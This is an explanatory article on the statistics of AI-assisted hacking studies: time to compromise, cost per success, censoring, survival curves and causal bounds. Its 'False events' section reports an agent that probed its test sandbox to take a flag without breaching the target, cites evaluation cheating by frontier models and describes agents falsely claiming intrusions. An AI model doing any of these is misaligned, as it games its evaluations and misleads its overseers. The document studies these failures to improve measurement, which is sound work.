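# Time to compromise and cost per success in comparisons of human and AI hacking

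## What do time to compromise and cost per success measure?

Time to compromise is the time an attacker takes to break into a computer system. Cost per success is everything an attacker spends, failures included, divided by the number of successful break-ins. Security engineers have estimated time to compromise since at least 2005, mostly to judge how much safer a repair makes a system. More recently, researchers have begun to run experiments in which people, AI systems, or people using AI attack the same test targets, to measure how much difference the AI makes. They usually report a success rate, the share of attempts that ended in a break-in.

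A success rate doesn't measure time or labour. Suppose two groups each attack a target ten times and succeed four times, a success rate of 40%. In one group, a skilled person works an eight-hour day on every attempt. In the other, a person spends twenty minutes per attempt starting an AI tool and checking on it. The manual group works 80 hours in total, or 20 hours per break-in. The group with the tool works 200 minutes, or 50 minutes per break-in. Given enough similar targets, one person working a 40-hour week could expect two break-ins by the manual method and 48 with the tool. Computing costs would reduce that advantage.

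### The arms and the outcomes

An arm is one condition in a comparison. Hacking studies can have three arms: people alone, an agent alone, and people working with an agent (the team arm). An agent is an AI model that runs commands and tools in a loop towards a goal. For example, it can scan a server, read the result and choose the next command without a person typing each step. Uplift is how much access to AI improves an outcome, compared with the outcome for the same or similar people without it.

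Two studies from RAND, a US research organisation, together nearly cover all three arms. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 participants a set of hacking challenges and let half of them use AI chatbots, which loosely matches the team arm. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, on the same challenges. A person monitored the agent and stepped in only to get around processes that had hung, so this was very nearly an agent working alone.

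Organisers' labels for arms can mislead. NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking competition, had human-only teams and "AI-agent teams". According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, the AI-agent teams had human oversight, which makes them a human-AI team arm. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes an in-person contest where participants intended to cooperate with an AI assistant, but many teams handed over whole tasks to it under time pressure. A study that classes those teams as "people working with AI" may be timing something much closer to an agent working alone. Recording human working time in every arm would help readers see how much people contributed.

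Compromise is the event a study counts as a successful intrusion. In many studies, this means retrieving a planted secret called a "flag", and the exercise is called a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge. In others, it means gaining a specified level of access to a machine.

Every study also has a session limit, at which it stops an attempt. RAND's human participants had eight hours. For agents the limit is often a number of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure and price a model's computing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a limit of 2.5 million tokens for the estimates that Help Net Security covers in *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A limit can also be a sum of money, as in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tested security agents under budget caps. It reports each result with its cost limit, tools and scoring rule instead of publishing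 a single ranking. A success rate is hard to interpret without its limit, because some failures are attempts that the limit cut short.

Time to compromise is the time from a stated start to the first compromise. If an attempt reaches the session limit without a compromise, we know only that its time to compromise is longer than the limit. Statisticians call such an attempt censored.

Cost per success has a simple formula. If an average attempt costs *c* and a share *p* of attempts succeed, then

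cost per success = total spending ÷ number of successes = *c* ÷ *p*.

In *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, the security firms Wiz Research and Irregular built ten websites, each with a flaw modelled on a real incident, and had agents try to find the flags. On three of the sites, agents succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs, at around $2 a run. Dividing the cost per run by the success rate gives about $3.33 to $6.67 per success, which is within the $1 to $10 range the firms report for those sites. On another site, no run succeeded, so the formula divides by zero and a study can report only how much it spent.

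Wiz Research and Irregular say their figure omits the cost of building the agent, adapting it to a particular target, and paying any people involved. They also say cost per success is the right measure when attackers can choose among many systems, retry without consequence, and accept occasional success. If a failed attempt alerts the defender, a retry is less likely to succeed, and the measure understates what a success would cost.

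### Where time to compromise comes from

Time to compromise is older than AI agents and began as a calculated estimate. In 2005, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory had to estimate how much a round of security fixes had reduced the risk to CS60, a small industrial control system of the kind that operates physical equipment. Their paper, *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005), defined time to compromise as the time an attacker needs to gain some level of privilege on a component, from an ordinary user's access rights to full administrative control.

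They had no attackers to time, so they derived the figure from two inputs: how many known vulnerabilities the component has, and how skilled the attacker is. A vulnerability is a flaw, and an exploit is the code or procedure that takes advantage of it. The model has three routes in:

- The attacker already holds an exploit that works. This takes one working day on average.
- A vulnerability is known, but the attacker must find or write the exploit. Each try takes 5.8 days, the average delay at that time between the announcement of a flaw and the appearance of exploit code.
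- No known vulnerability is of use to this attacker, who has to wait for a new one or discover it. This takes weeks or months, depending on skill.

The chance of already holding an exploit is P₁ = 1 − e^(−vm/k), where *v* is the number of vulnerabilities on the component, *m* the number of exploits the attacker has, and *k* the 9,447 vulnerabilities then in a public database. McQueen and colleagues set *m* at 50 for a novice and 450 for an expert. The expected time to compromise is then a weighted average of the three routes:

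T = t₁P₁ + t₂(1 − P₁)(1 − u) + t₃u(1 − P₁),

where t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the mean times of the routes in the order above and *u* is the probability that none of the known vulnerabilities is usable at the attacker's level of skill.

The weakest machine in CS60 had 19 relevant vulnerabilities, which gives a P₁ of about 0.60 for an expert. The model assumes that an expert can write an exploit for any known flaw, so *u* is zero and one try is enough. The expected time is therefore 0.60 × 1 day plus 0.40 × 5.8 days, or 2.9 days. For a novice, the same formula gives 55.5 days. After fixes reduced the machine's vulnerabilities to 11, the expected time rose to 3.8 days for an expert and 79.1 days for a novice.

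McQueen and colleagues describe this as an increase of 13% to 30%, depending on skill, but their own figures give 15% to 43%. The lower range results only from dividing the increase by the new time instead of the old one, a small error that shows why percentage changes in time need a stated baseline.

McQueen and colleagues state that they had not validated their estimates. They set the share of vulnerabilities that each skill level could exploit from one team expert's judgment of 20 vulnerabilities. They based the number of exploits at each level on a guess about exponential growth, and they call their assumption that exploits are spread evenly over vulnerabilities incorrect. The model gives a consistent way to compare one system before and after a change, but it cannot predict how long a given person or agent will need. Measuring that requires timed attempts.

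A year later the same team extended the measure from single components to whole attacks. *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2006) introduced the compromise graph. Each node is a stage an attack can reach, such as user access on one machine or administrator access on another, and each edge gives the expected time to get from one stage to the next. The times along a path add up to the expected time for the whole attack, and the shortest path matters most because it is the most likely way in. For an expert attacking CS60, the shortest path took an expected 5.9 days, with one day for reconnaissance, 2.9 days to breach the weakest machine and two days to take control of the unit that operates the physical equipment.

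McQueen and colleagues converted time to risk by assuming that the probability of a successful attack is inversely proportional to the time it takes, so doubling the time halves the risk. They chose this rule partly for its simplicity and admitted that nobody knew how a longer time affects an attacker.

The approach still spread. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013), a survey of more than thirty ways to draw attacks as graphs, gives compromise graphs their own entry and traces a later method by Byres and Leversage directly to them. *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise* presents a framework of that type that divides the network into attack zones. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* is a later revision that addresses mathematical and methodological shortcomings of the original. These are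 all models, and present-day trials use the same name for the outcome but share little of the method.

### When the clock starts and what stops it

A trial measures time directly instead of estimating it from the model's assumptions, but the researchers must choose when to start timing. They could start when the attacker receives the briefing, when the tools are ready, or when the attacker sends the first command to the target.

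The choice of when to start the clock can reverse a result. Suppose everyone takes 30 minutes to read the briefing. A person working alone then needs an hour to reach the flag. A person with an agent needs 45 minutes to install and configure it, and the agent then reaches the flag in 20 minutes. The agent is three times as fast if the clock starts at the first command (20 minutes against 60), but the person alone is slightly faster if it starts at the briefing (90 minutes against 95). Either count can be fair. Installation happens once, so over ten similar targets it adds 4.5 minutes to each. A study of mass attacks can therefore spread it out, but a study of a single urgent attack has to count all 45 minutes.

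Competitions often start the clock even earlier. *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team*, a report by Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests, measures the median time to solve a challenge from the start of the event. The median fell from 1,564 minutes in 2024 to 978 in 2025 and 827 in 2026. These times include sleep, meals and work on other challenges, so a team that first opens a challenge on the second day and solves it in ten minutes is recorded as taking more than 1,440 minutes. Teams may have become faster at each challenge, or they may have started more challenges at once, and these times don't show which. The company also cautions that the number and mix of challenges changed from year to year.

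A fair comparison also requires that nobody has a head start. Wiz Research and Irregular report giving a real incident first to an agent and then to a human investigator. The agent worked for about an hour, made some 500 tool calls and found nothing. The human took about five minutes to find the cause, a management page open to the internet with its default password still in place. But the two times are for different tasks, because the investigator had watched the agent fail and knew which approaches hadn't worked. The agent had begun with three directories from an earlier scan and stayed within them. A target left over from an earlier attempt causes the same problem. In Sperisen and colleagues' tests, one agent picked up progress that a different model had already made.

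Any node in a compromise graph can serve as the point where timing stops. The two usual choices are the first foothold, meaning any working access inside the target, and the final objective, such as control of the equipment. In the Idaho team's figures for a beginner, the fixes to CS60 lengthened the time to breach the weakest machine from 13.2 to 15.2 days, about 15%. But the beginner then needed an estimated 60 more days to learn to control the equipment, which the fixes did not change. With reconnaissance included, the time to the final objective rose from 74.2 to 76.2 days, less than 3%.

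The same effect appears in trials with people. Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain of attack steps, and that almost nobody, with or without AI, finished the harder chains. Measuring time to the first step therefore shows uplift from AI, while measuring time to the last step of a hard chain leaves nearly every attempt censored, meaning it ended before the person succeeded. Studies that record both times let readers see how much the result depends on the endpoint.

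Someone or something then has to confirm the compromise. A flag makes this easy, since the attacker either submits the right string or does not. Wiz Research and Irregular found that agents working without flags reported intrusions that had not happened, exaggerated minor findings and had trouble telling useful access from noise. Outside a CTF, then, an agent's own claim of success is not enough to establish the time to compromise. If an agent claims success after 40 minutes and a person takes another 30 to confirm it, the time to a confirmed compromise is 70 minutes. The person's time counts as labour even when the claim turns out to be false. Checking a flag takes almost no labour, so tests with flags make agents look cheaper than they would be on a real network.

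### Four ways to count effort

McQueen and colleagues treated time to compromise as a measure of effort, provided that the attacker expends effort uniformly. This condition is reasonable for one person at one keyboard but harder to apply to even two people. They wanted to use an earlier experiment by Jonsson, in which pairs of amateur attackers needed about four hours on average for a compromise. They could not tell whether four hours was the pair's combined time or the time each attacker spent, which would make eight hours in total. They chose eight, "somewhat arbitrarily" in their own words, and the model's figure of one working day comes from that choice.

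Agents make the ambiguity much larger, because one person can run several of them and leave them unattended. Suppose an operator starts four agents on the same target, spends 40 minutes attending to them, and stops them all when one achieves the first compromise after three hours. The time to compromise could be recorded as three hours of elapsed time, 12 agent-hours or 40 minutes of operator time.

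| Count | What it adds up | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Clock time from the start to the first compromise | 3 hours |
| Operator-hours | Human working time on the attempt | 0.67 hours |
| Agent running time | Running time summed over all agents | 12 agent-hours |
| Tokens | Text that the model read and wrote, over all agents | Not derivable from the times; the study must log it |

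Elapsed time matters to a defender, who has three hours to notice the attack. Operator-hours determine how many attacks a small group can run at once. At 40 minutes of attention in every three hours, one operator could in principle run four such attacks at once, as long as they did not need attention at the same time. Tokens determine most of the computing cost. Agent running time is the least informative of the four measures for cost, because an agent waiting for a slow network scan or a hung process accumulates hours while using almost no tokens. It does show how much parallel work was done within a short elapsed time.

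Operator-hours are the hardest to record. The 40 minutes might be the time the operator spent typing, the time spent typing, reading output and thinking, or all the time the operator had to stay at the desk. The study of the penetration-testing agent ARTEMIS used the narrowest of these measures, active typing time. An operator who has to stay within reach for three hours to give 40 minutes of attention costs the employer three hours of pay, unless other work fills the gaps.

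Much confusion comes from comparing different kinds of hours, such as elapsed time and labour. Crosley's blog post *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* quotes an April 2026 AISI report on a reverse-engineering challenge, in which the solver works out what a program does without its source code. An expert needed roughly 12 hours, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved it without human help in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, for $1.73 in computing. The expert's 12 hours are presumably both elapsed time and labour, but the model's ten minutes are elapsed time and agent running time. The ratio of about 69 to 1 therefore compares elapsed times. No ratio can express the difference in labour for that run, because the model needed no human labour during it, and the difference in cost depends on what the expert earns.

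Running agents in parallel also makes it unclear what counts as an attempt. The operator with four agents made either one successful attempt or four attempts, of which one succeeded and three ended after three hours without a compromise. The success rate is 100% by the first count and 25% by the second. By both counts, the elapsed time to the first compromise is three hours and the cost per success is 12 agent-hours. Cost per success is therefore more robust than the success rate here, provided that it includes the nine hours used by the three unsuccessful agents. Reporting only the successful agent's three hours would understate the cost by a factor of four.

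### False events

A flag proves a compromise only if the agent has to compromise the target to get it. On one of Wiz Research and Irregular's sites, an agent got the flag another way. After its web attacks failed, the agent began to probe the sandbox, the closed environment in which the testers ran it. A configuration error had left the sandbox with an open connection to a database with information about the running agents, and the flag was in that database. The agent submitted the flag, which counted as a success under the scoring rule even though the agent had not compromised the website. The testers noticed and repaired the sandbox.

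This is a false event, because the study's criterion for compromise is met through a fault in the test environment. Such cases are not rare. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) found that every model the institute had checked for cheating sometimes attempted it in its cyber evaluations.

A single false compromise distorts the success rate, the cost per success and the time to compromise. Suppose one arm of a study makes ten attempts at $2 each and records four compromises, one of them false. Counting all four gives a success rate of 40% and a cost of $5.00 per success, but the correct figures are 30% and $6.67. The false compromise also adds a time to compromise for an attempt that may never have compromised its target.

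Deleting the attempt is also a mistake, because it removes a probable failure and leaves three successes in nine. The agent in the Wiz and Irregular test turned to the sandbox after its attacks on the website had failed, and false events in general seem likely to occur mostly in attempts that are going badly. It is better to keep the attempt, treat it as censored at the moment the agent left the target, and leave its $2 in the total. The data then show that no real compromise had happened by that time.

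Deciding which events are false takes care because real intruders have no rules to break. As Wiz Research and Irregular note, an unexpected way in is as good as any other in an actual attack. A useful test is whether the fault would exist outside the laboratory. A database listing the testers' agents and their flags fails this test because no company's network contains one. Badly configured servers are common in real networks, so a study has to decide before the first attempt whether getting in through one next to the intended target will count.

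## How should attempts that run out of time be counted?

A censored attempt, one that ended before any compromise, might have succeeded ten minutes later, or might never have succeeded. Medical statisticians have the same problem when a trial ends with many patients still alive, and their methods also apply to hacking studies.

In a hypothetical trial, twenty people attack identical copies of one target, with one attempt each and an eight-hour limit. Ten of them, chosen at random, work with an AI agent, and the other ten work alone.

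| Arm | Hours at which attempts succeeded | Failures at 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6 |
| Team | 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 7 | 2 |

### Three misleading shortcuts

The easiest way to handle the failures is to leave them out and compare only the solvers, the people who succeeded. Their median time is 2.5 hours for people alone and 4 hours for the team, so the agent appears to lengthen the work by 60%.

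But the team was never behind. After one hour it had two successes and people working alone had one. After four hours each arm had four. Nobody working alone succeeded after that, but the team had four more successes, at 5, 6, 7 and 7 hours. Those late successes raise the median time of the team's solvers. If those four people had failed, that median would be 1.5 hours and the team would look faster than people working alone. Comparing only solvers can therefore make an arm look faster because more of its attempts failed.

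Researchers sometimes have good reasons to use only successful attempts. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, needed to know how long its tasks take people. From about 460 attempts, it kept 286 successful ones at its main set of tasks, dropping failures, attempts at other tasks and attempts that used forbidden AI tools. METR explains that many failures had little to do with how long a task takes. Some people lacked the right expertise, and some may have got bored. The payment scheme also encouraged people to give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

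The researchers acknowledge that this makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long ones, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. METR (2026) later added that treating a failed attempt of X hours as evidence that the task takes more than X hours would increase its measured task lengths. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates the length of tasks AI models can complete without writing out their reasoning, also uses only the correct attempts, 495 out of 733, for its newly collected human times.

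This bias may be tolerable when estimating how long a task takes, but it does more harm when comparing arms, because they usually fail at different rates and the bias doesn't cancel out. The best-known speed figures for people hacking with AI compare only those who solved the challenges. Aguirre and colleagues timed the participants who completed a challenge, and Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* uses the median time among teams that solved each one.

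Another shortcut is to record failures as successes at the time limit. The six failed attempts by people alone then count as break-ins at exactly eight hours. The median for people alone becomes 8 hours, although only four of the ten got in. The average time is 5.8 hours for people alone and 4.8 for the team, but both figures depend on the limit. If the trial had run for 24 hours and nobody else had succeeded, the averages would be 15.4 and 8.0 hours.

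Some failed attempts end before the time limit. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 2,893 attempts by members of the public at a test made of interactive games. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, and the median successful one lasted 8.1 minutes. If researchers counted such failures as successes at the moment the players stopped, the people who gave up fastest would look like the fastest solvers.

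Reporting only the success rate avoids both errors, but it leaves out how quickly the successes came, and the result depends on the time limit. In the invented trial, the rate correctly favors the team, at 80% against 40% for people alone. The team's rate would also be 80% if all eight successes had come in the first hour. With a four-hour limit, the same twenty people would have had a 40% success rate in each arm, and the study would have reported no uplift.

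### Building the survival curve

A survival curve shows the share of attempts that have not yet succeeded at each moment. It starts at 1 and steps down with every success. The standard way to estimate it is the Kaplan-Meier method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958.

The calculation moves through the times at which somebody succeeded. At each such time tᵢ, it uses two counts. The number at risk, nᵢ, is how many attempts were still running just before tᵢ, and dᵢ is how many of them succeeded at tᵢ. The fraction dᵢ/nᵢ estimates the hazard, the rate of success among attempts that have not yet succeeded. The remaining share, 1 − dᵢ/nᵢ, gets past that time without a success. The curve at time *t* is the product of these shares:

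S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), taken over all success times tᵢ up to *t*.

For the team, two of ten attempts succeed at one hour, so the curve falls to 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. At two hours, one of the remaining eight succeeds, and the curve falls to 0.8 × 7/8 = 0.7. At three hours, one of seven succeeds, which gives 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6. The full calculation for both arms is:

| Hour | Alone: at risk | Alone: successes | Alone: S(t) | Team: at risk | Team: successes | Team: S(t) |
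|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 0.8 | 8 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 0.7 | 7 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 0.6 | 6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 0.6 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.6 | 5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 6 | 0 | 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 6 | 0 | 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The multiplication matters when an attempt ends early without a success. Here every failure lasted the full eight hours, so S(t) is simply the share of the ten attempts that had not succeeded by time t. But suppose that one of the six people who worked alone and failed had to stop after 2.5 hours because the test server crashed. That attempt counts as at risk at one and two hours, but not afterwards. At three hours, one of seven remaining attempts succeeds instead of one of eight, and at four hours one of six instead of one of seven. The curve ends at 0.8 × 6/7 × 5/6 = 0.57, so the estimated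 share of successes is 43%.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate counts the 2.5 hours in which the person had not succeeded, and assumes that in the hours the crash cut off they would have had the same chance of success as people still working at that point. The result lies between those of two simpler methods. Counting the crash as a full eight-hour failure gives 40%, and deleting the attempt gives four successes in nine, or 44%.

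The survival curve assumes that attempts that ended early had the same prospects as those that continued. A server crash usually meets this condition because it affects good and bad attempts alike. A session limit that stops everyone at the same point also meets it. People who quit because nothing is working probably had worse prospects than those who stayed, which makes the curve fall too fast and overstate success.

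The limit can also bias the curve if the two use different units. Suppose a study stops each agent after a fixed number of tokens but plots time in hours. Runs that use tokens quickly then drop out of the data after fewer hours than slow runs. If the fast runs are also more or less likely to succeed than the slow ones, the curve is biased. Plotting the curve in tokens avoids this, because every run that exhausts its allowance stops at the same point on the axis.

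Researchers already keep records of this kind for AI models. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) studies models answering questions under a token cap. Each record gives the length at which the model stopped, the cap, and a code for the outcome. Answers that hit the cap stay in the data as censored records. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) counts time in steps for episodes that end at an agent's first claim, and censors any agent that has made none by step 20.

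### The median and the restricted mean time

The median time to compromise is the earliest time at which the survival curve falls to 0.5 or below. For the team, that is 5 hours, though some software would report 5.5, the midpoint, because the curve stays at exactly 0.5 until hour 6. For people alone, the curve never falls below 0.6, so the correct entry is "not reached", which means that more than half of the attempts would have needed over eight hours. A study can also report an earlier point on the curve, such as the time by which a quarter of attempts had succeeded, which was two hours for the team and three for people alone.

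This median is easy to confuse with the solvers' median, even in a paper that uses survival curves. In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) sent 60 harmful requests to each of three small language models, repeating each request up to ten times until the model complied. Topol lists a median of two tries for Llama 3.2, but 90% of the requests had still not worked after ten, so the survival median was not reached. The listed median for Phi-3 Mini is also two tries, but its survival curve was at 0.57 after five tries and 0.48 after ten, so the true median is from six to ten tries. The listed medians appear to cover only the requests that worked. They make the two models look equally quick to comply, although Llama 3.2 complied with 10% of the requests and Phi-3 Mini with 52%.

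Since nobody knows how long the failed attempts would have taken, researchers cannot calculate an ordinary average time to compromise. They can calculate the restricted mean time, the average time spent per attempt up to a fixed limit τ, with failures counted at the limit:

restricted mean = average of min(T, τ) = area under S(t) from 0 to τ,

where T is the time to compromise. Since the curve is a staircase, its area is a sum of rectangles, each as wide as the gap between successes and as high as the curve over that gap. With τ at 8 hours:

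- People alone: 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.6 = 5.8 hours.
- Team: 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 4.8 hours.

On average, the team spent one hour less per attempt within the eight-hour window. The two figures equal the averages from the shortcut that records failures as successes at the limit, because every failure lasted eight hours. But a restricted mean of 5.8 hours describes time spent within the window and doesn't imply that anyone succeeded at hour eight. Because it measures time spent, it is also a natural starting point for working out costs.

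A restricted mean needs to be reported with its time limit, and means from two studies are comparable only at the same limit. If one study stopped at four hours and another at eight, an analyst with the full records of the longer study can recompute its mean at four hours. In the invented trial, a four-hour limit gives a mean of 3.4 hours for people alone and 3.1 for the team, so most of the team's advantage comes from the second half of the session.

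Medical trials more often summarise two curves with a hazard ratio, the hazard in one arm divided by the hazard in the other. This assumes that the ratio stays constant over time. In *Restricted mean survival time*, Royston and Parmar (2013) proposed the restricted mean as an alternative because recent trials had shown that the assumption can fail. It fails in the invented trial too. The hazards are nearly equal at two and three hours, but after four hours the hazard for people alone is zero while the team keeps succeeding, so no single ratio describes both periods.

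None of this makes up for a small sample. With ten attempts per arm, the one-hour difference has a standard error of about 1.3 hours, so chance could easily have produced it. If times varied this much, researchers would need roughly 130 attempts per arm to detect a one-hour difference four times out of five at the 5% significance level. For comparison, RAND's trial had 157 participants in total.

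### Why the solvers are not comparable

The random draw gives the two groups of ten the same skill, patience and experience on average. It doesn't make the people who succeeded comparable, because working with an agent changes who succeeds. The four who succeeded alone were probably among the strongest in their group. The eight who succeeded with the agent probably include similarly strong people and also weaker ones, who would have failed without the agent and needed longer even with it.

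As a result, a solvers-only comparison can make the agent appear to slow people down even when it slows nobody. Suppose the four strongest of ten people would take 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours alone, and 1, 1, 2 and 3 hours with the agent. Four weaker people would fail alone but succeed with the agent at 5, 6, 7 and 7 hours. The last two would fail either way. The agent saves three people an hour each and lets four more succeed, yet the solvers' median time rises from 2.5 to 4 hours.

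Medical statisticians call this problem truncation by death. A trial may measure patients' quality of life a year after treatment, but patients who have died have no quality of life to measure. If the treatment saves some very ill patients, they can lower the average among treated survivors and make the treatment appear harmful. According to *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2016), a direct comparison of survivors has no causal interpretation, because the survivors in the two arms already differed at the start. *A unified framework for bounding causal effects* (2024) calls the comparison a natural but crude temptation. Comparing only the people who solved a hacking task raises the same problem, with those who failed in place of the patients who died.

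The same thing happens with targets when a study compares an agent with people. Suppose people solve only the three easiest of ten challenges, taking an hour on each. An agent solves the same three in 20 minutes each and the other seven in two hours each. The agent's average over its solved challenges is 90 minutes, so it appears slower than the people, who averaged an hour. Comparing them only on the three challenges that both solved removes the difference in difficulty. But if some people failed those three challenges too, the average time for each challenge still depends on who solved it.

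### What the data can still show about solvers

The restricted mean avoids the selection problem because it uses all twenty attempts, and it describes the effect on the whole group. Researchers who are mainly worried about already skilled attackers may want to know something narrower: whether an agent speeds up people who would have succeeded without it. Nobody can watch the same person attack the same unfamiliar target both with and without the agent, but the data do set limits on the answer.

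The calculation assumes that anyone who would solve the challenge alone would also solve it with the agent. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity. *Using Survival Information in Truncation by Death Problems Without the Monotonicity Assumption* (2018) explains that in medicine it means anyone who would survive without the treatment would also survive with it. Under this assumption, the 40% success rate of people working alone is an estimate of the share who would solve the challenge either way. The team's 80% must then consist of that 40% and another 40% who would solve it only with the agent. So about four of the team's eight solvers would have solved it alone, but nobody knows which four.

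A method that Lee published in 2009, and that *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) sets out, deals with this by working through the extremes:

1. Assume the four were the fastest solvers in the team, at 1, 1, 2 and 3 hours. Their average is 1.75 hours.
2. Assume the four were the slowest, at 5, 6, 7 and 7 hours. Their average is 6.25 hours.
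3. Compare each with the 2.5-hour average of the people who solved alone.

The agent's average effect on people who would solve the task with or without it therefore lies between 45 minutes saved and 3 hours 45 minutes lost. We cannot tell from these figures whether the agent speeds these people up or slows them down, though comparing only solvers seems to support a much stronger conclusion.

The range narrows if we assume that people who would succeed alone are, on average, at least as fast with the agent as people who need it, which seems likely. Their average with the agent is then at most 4 hours, the average for all of the team's solvers, and the largest possible loss shrinks to 1.5 hours. The data cannot confirm this assumption, though a skill test before the trial would give some evidence about who the likely solvers were. Medical researchers have tightened such bounds in a similar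 way, using information about patients from before treatment.

Monotonicity may be false, because an agent can send a person down a dead end for hours on a challenge they might have solved alone. Without the assumption, the share who would solve either way could be as low as 20%, because success rates of 40% and 80% must overlap by at least that much. The effect could then be anywhere from 2.5 hours saved to 5.5 hours lost. All of these ranges are also calculated as if the observed shares were exact, but ten attempts per arm are too few to justify that. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), putting a margin of error around such bounds requires non-standard methods.

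### What a study has to publish

Other researchers can redo these calculations only if they have a record of every attempt, including failures, with its arm, its stopping time and whether it ended in a compromise. For the invented trial, that record takes twenty lines. The study must also state its session limit, and any survival curve should show how many attempts were still running over time. Without those counts, readers couldn't tell that only four attempts were still running in the team arm when its curve fell from 0.4 to 0.2 at seven hours.

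A success rate and a median time among solvers are not enough to calculate other measures, such as the restricted mean. Suppose a study reports that 80% of ten attempts succeeded within eight hours, with a median of 4 hours among solvers. The invented team fits this description, with a restricted mean of 4.8 hours. A team with five successes at 4 hours and three at 7 also fits, but its restricted mean is 5.7 hours, almost the same as for people alone.

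When medical trials publish only their curves, analysts sometimes have to rebuild the data from them. *Pitfall in the Design and Analysis of Comparative Oncology Trials* does this for KEYNOTE-604, a lung cancer trial that reported a hazard ratio of 0.75 for the time until the disease progressed or the patient died. The rebuilt curves were intertwined for the first four months, and their medians were close, at 4.3 and 4.5 months. The hazard ratio alone would have suggested a clear and steady benefit.

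The records should also say why each attempt ended, since a crash, a person giving up and the session limit should be treated differently. If one person makes several attempts, each record needs an identifier for that person. A fast hacker who attacks five targets gives less independent evidence than five different hackers, so an analyst who cannot link the attempts will overstate the certainty of the result. This information is easy to lose. *Think Fast* had 31 participation records from two sources that shared no stable identifier, so it could not determine how many different people took part.

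## Which statistical model fits when attackers quit, are refused or face a target they cannot break?

Survival curves and restricted means require no assumptions about how success times are distributed. Researchers usually also want to test whether chance could explain the gap between two curves, and to summarize the size of that gap in a single number. The standard methods for both require stronger assumptions, which often fail in hacking studies because some attempts end early for non-random reasons and others could never have succeeded.

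### Testing whether two curves differ

The log-rank test compares each arm's successes with the number expected if the arms did not differ. Each arm's expected share of the successes at a given time is proportional to how many of its attempts are still running. In the invented trial of twenty attempts, three succeeded at one hour, when each arm had ten running, so the team's expected share was 1.5. Two more succeeded at two hours, when the team had 8 of the 17 attempts still running, so its expected share was 0.94. Through hour seven, the team's expected successes add up to 5.59, compared with the 8 it had.

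The test statistic, as *Estimating Survival Functions in Children With Malaria in South Sudan* writes it out, is

χ² = (O − E)² ÷ V,

where O is the number of successes observed in one arm, E is the number expected, and V is the variance of the difference. The variance is the sum, over all success times, of n₁n₂d(n − d) ÷ n²(n − 1), where n₁ and n₂ are the attempts still running in the two arms, n is their total and d is the number of successes at that time.

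In the invented trial, V is 2.77 and χ² is 2.09. If the agent made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance.

The test sums signed differences, so an early lead for one arm can cancel a late lead for the other. Two curves that cross can therefore give a χ² near zero even when they differ greatly.

### Hazard ratios and time ratios

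The usual measure of size is the hazard ratio from a Cox model. The model assumes that

h_team(t) = e^β × h_alone(t),

where h is the hazard in each arm and e^β is the hazard ratio. At each success, the model gives the probability that it fell in the arm where it did, given how many attempts each arm still had running. The software then picks the β that makes the whole observed sequence most probable. It never has to estimate the hazard itself, which is why researchers can use the model without knowing the shape of the curves.

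The invented trial gives a hazard ratio of about 2.4, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.7 to 8. *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, an early guide for medical researchers, gives a quicker estimate by hand, dividing each arm's observed events by its expected events and then dividing one result by the other. Here that is (8 ÷ 5.59) ÷ (4 ÷ 6.41), or 2.3.

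The figure of 2.4 means that, at any given moment, a team attempt still in progress is 2.4 times as likely to succeed in the next minute as a solo attempt still in progress. It does not mean that teams are 2.4 times as fast or that they succeed 2.4 times as often (they succeed twice as often).

Even the correct reading is wrong for this trial, because the ratio isn't constant. It is about 1.1 over the first four hours and infinite afterwards, and 2.4 is an average over the two periods. If the ratio were constant at 2.4, the team's curve would equal the solo curve raised to the power 2.4. The solo curve is at 0.6 at four hours, so the team's would be at about 0.6^2.4, or 0.29, but the two curves meet at that time.

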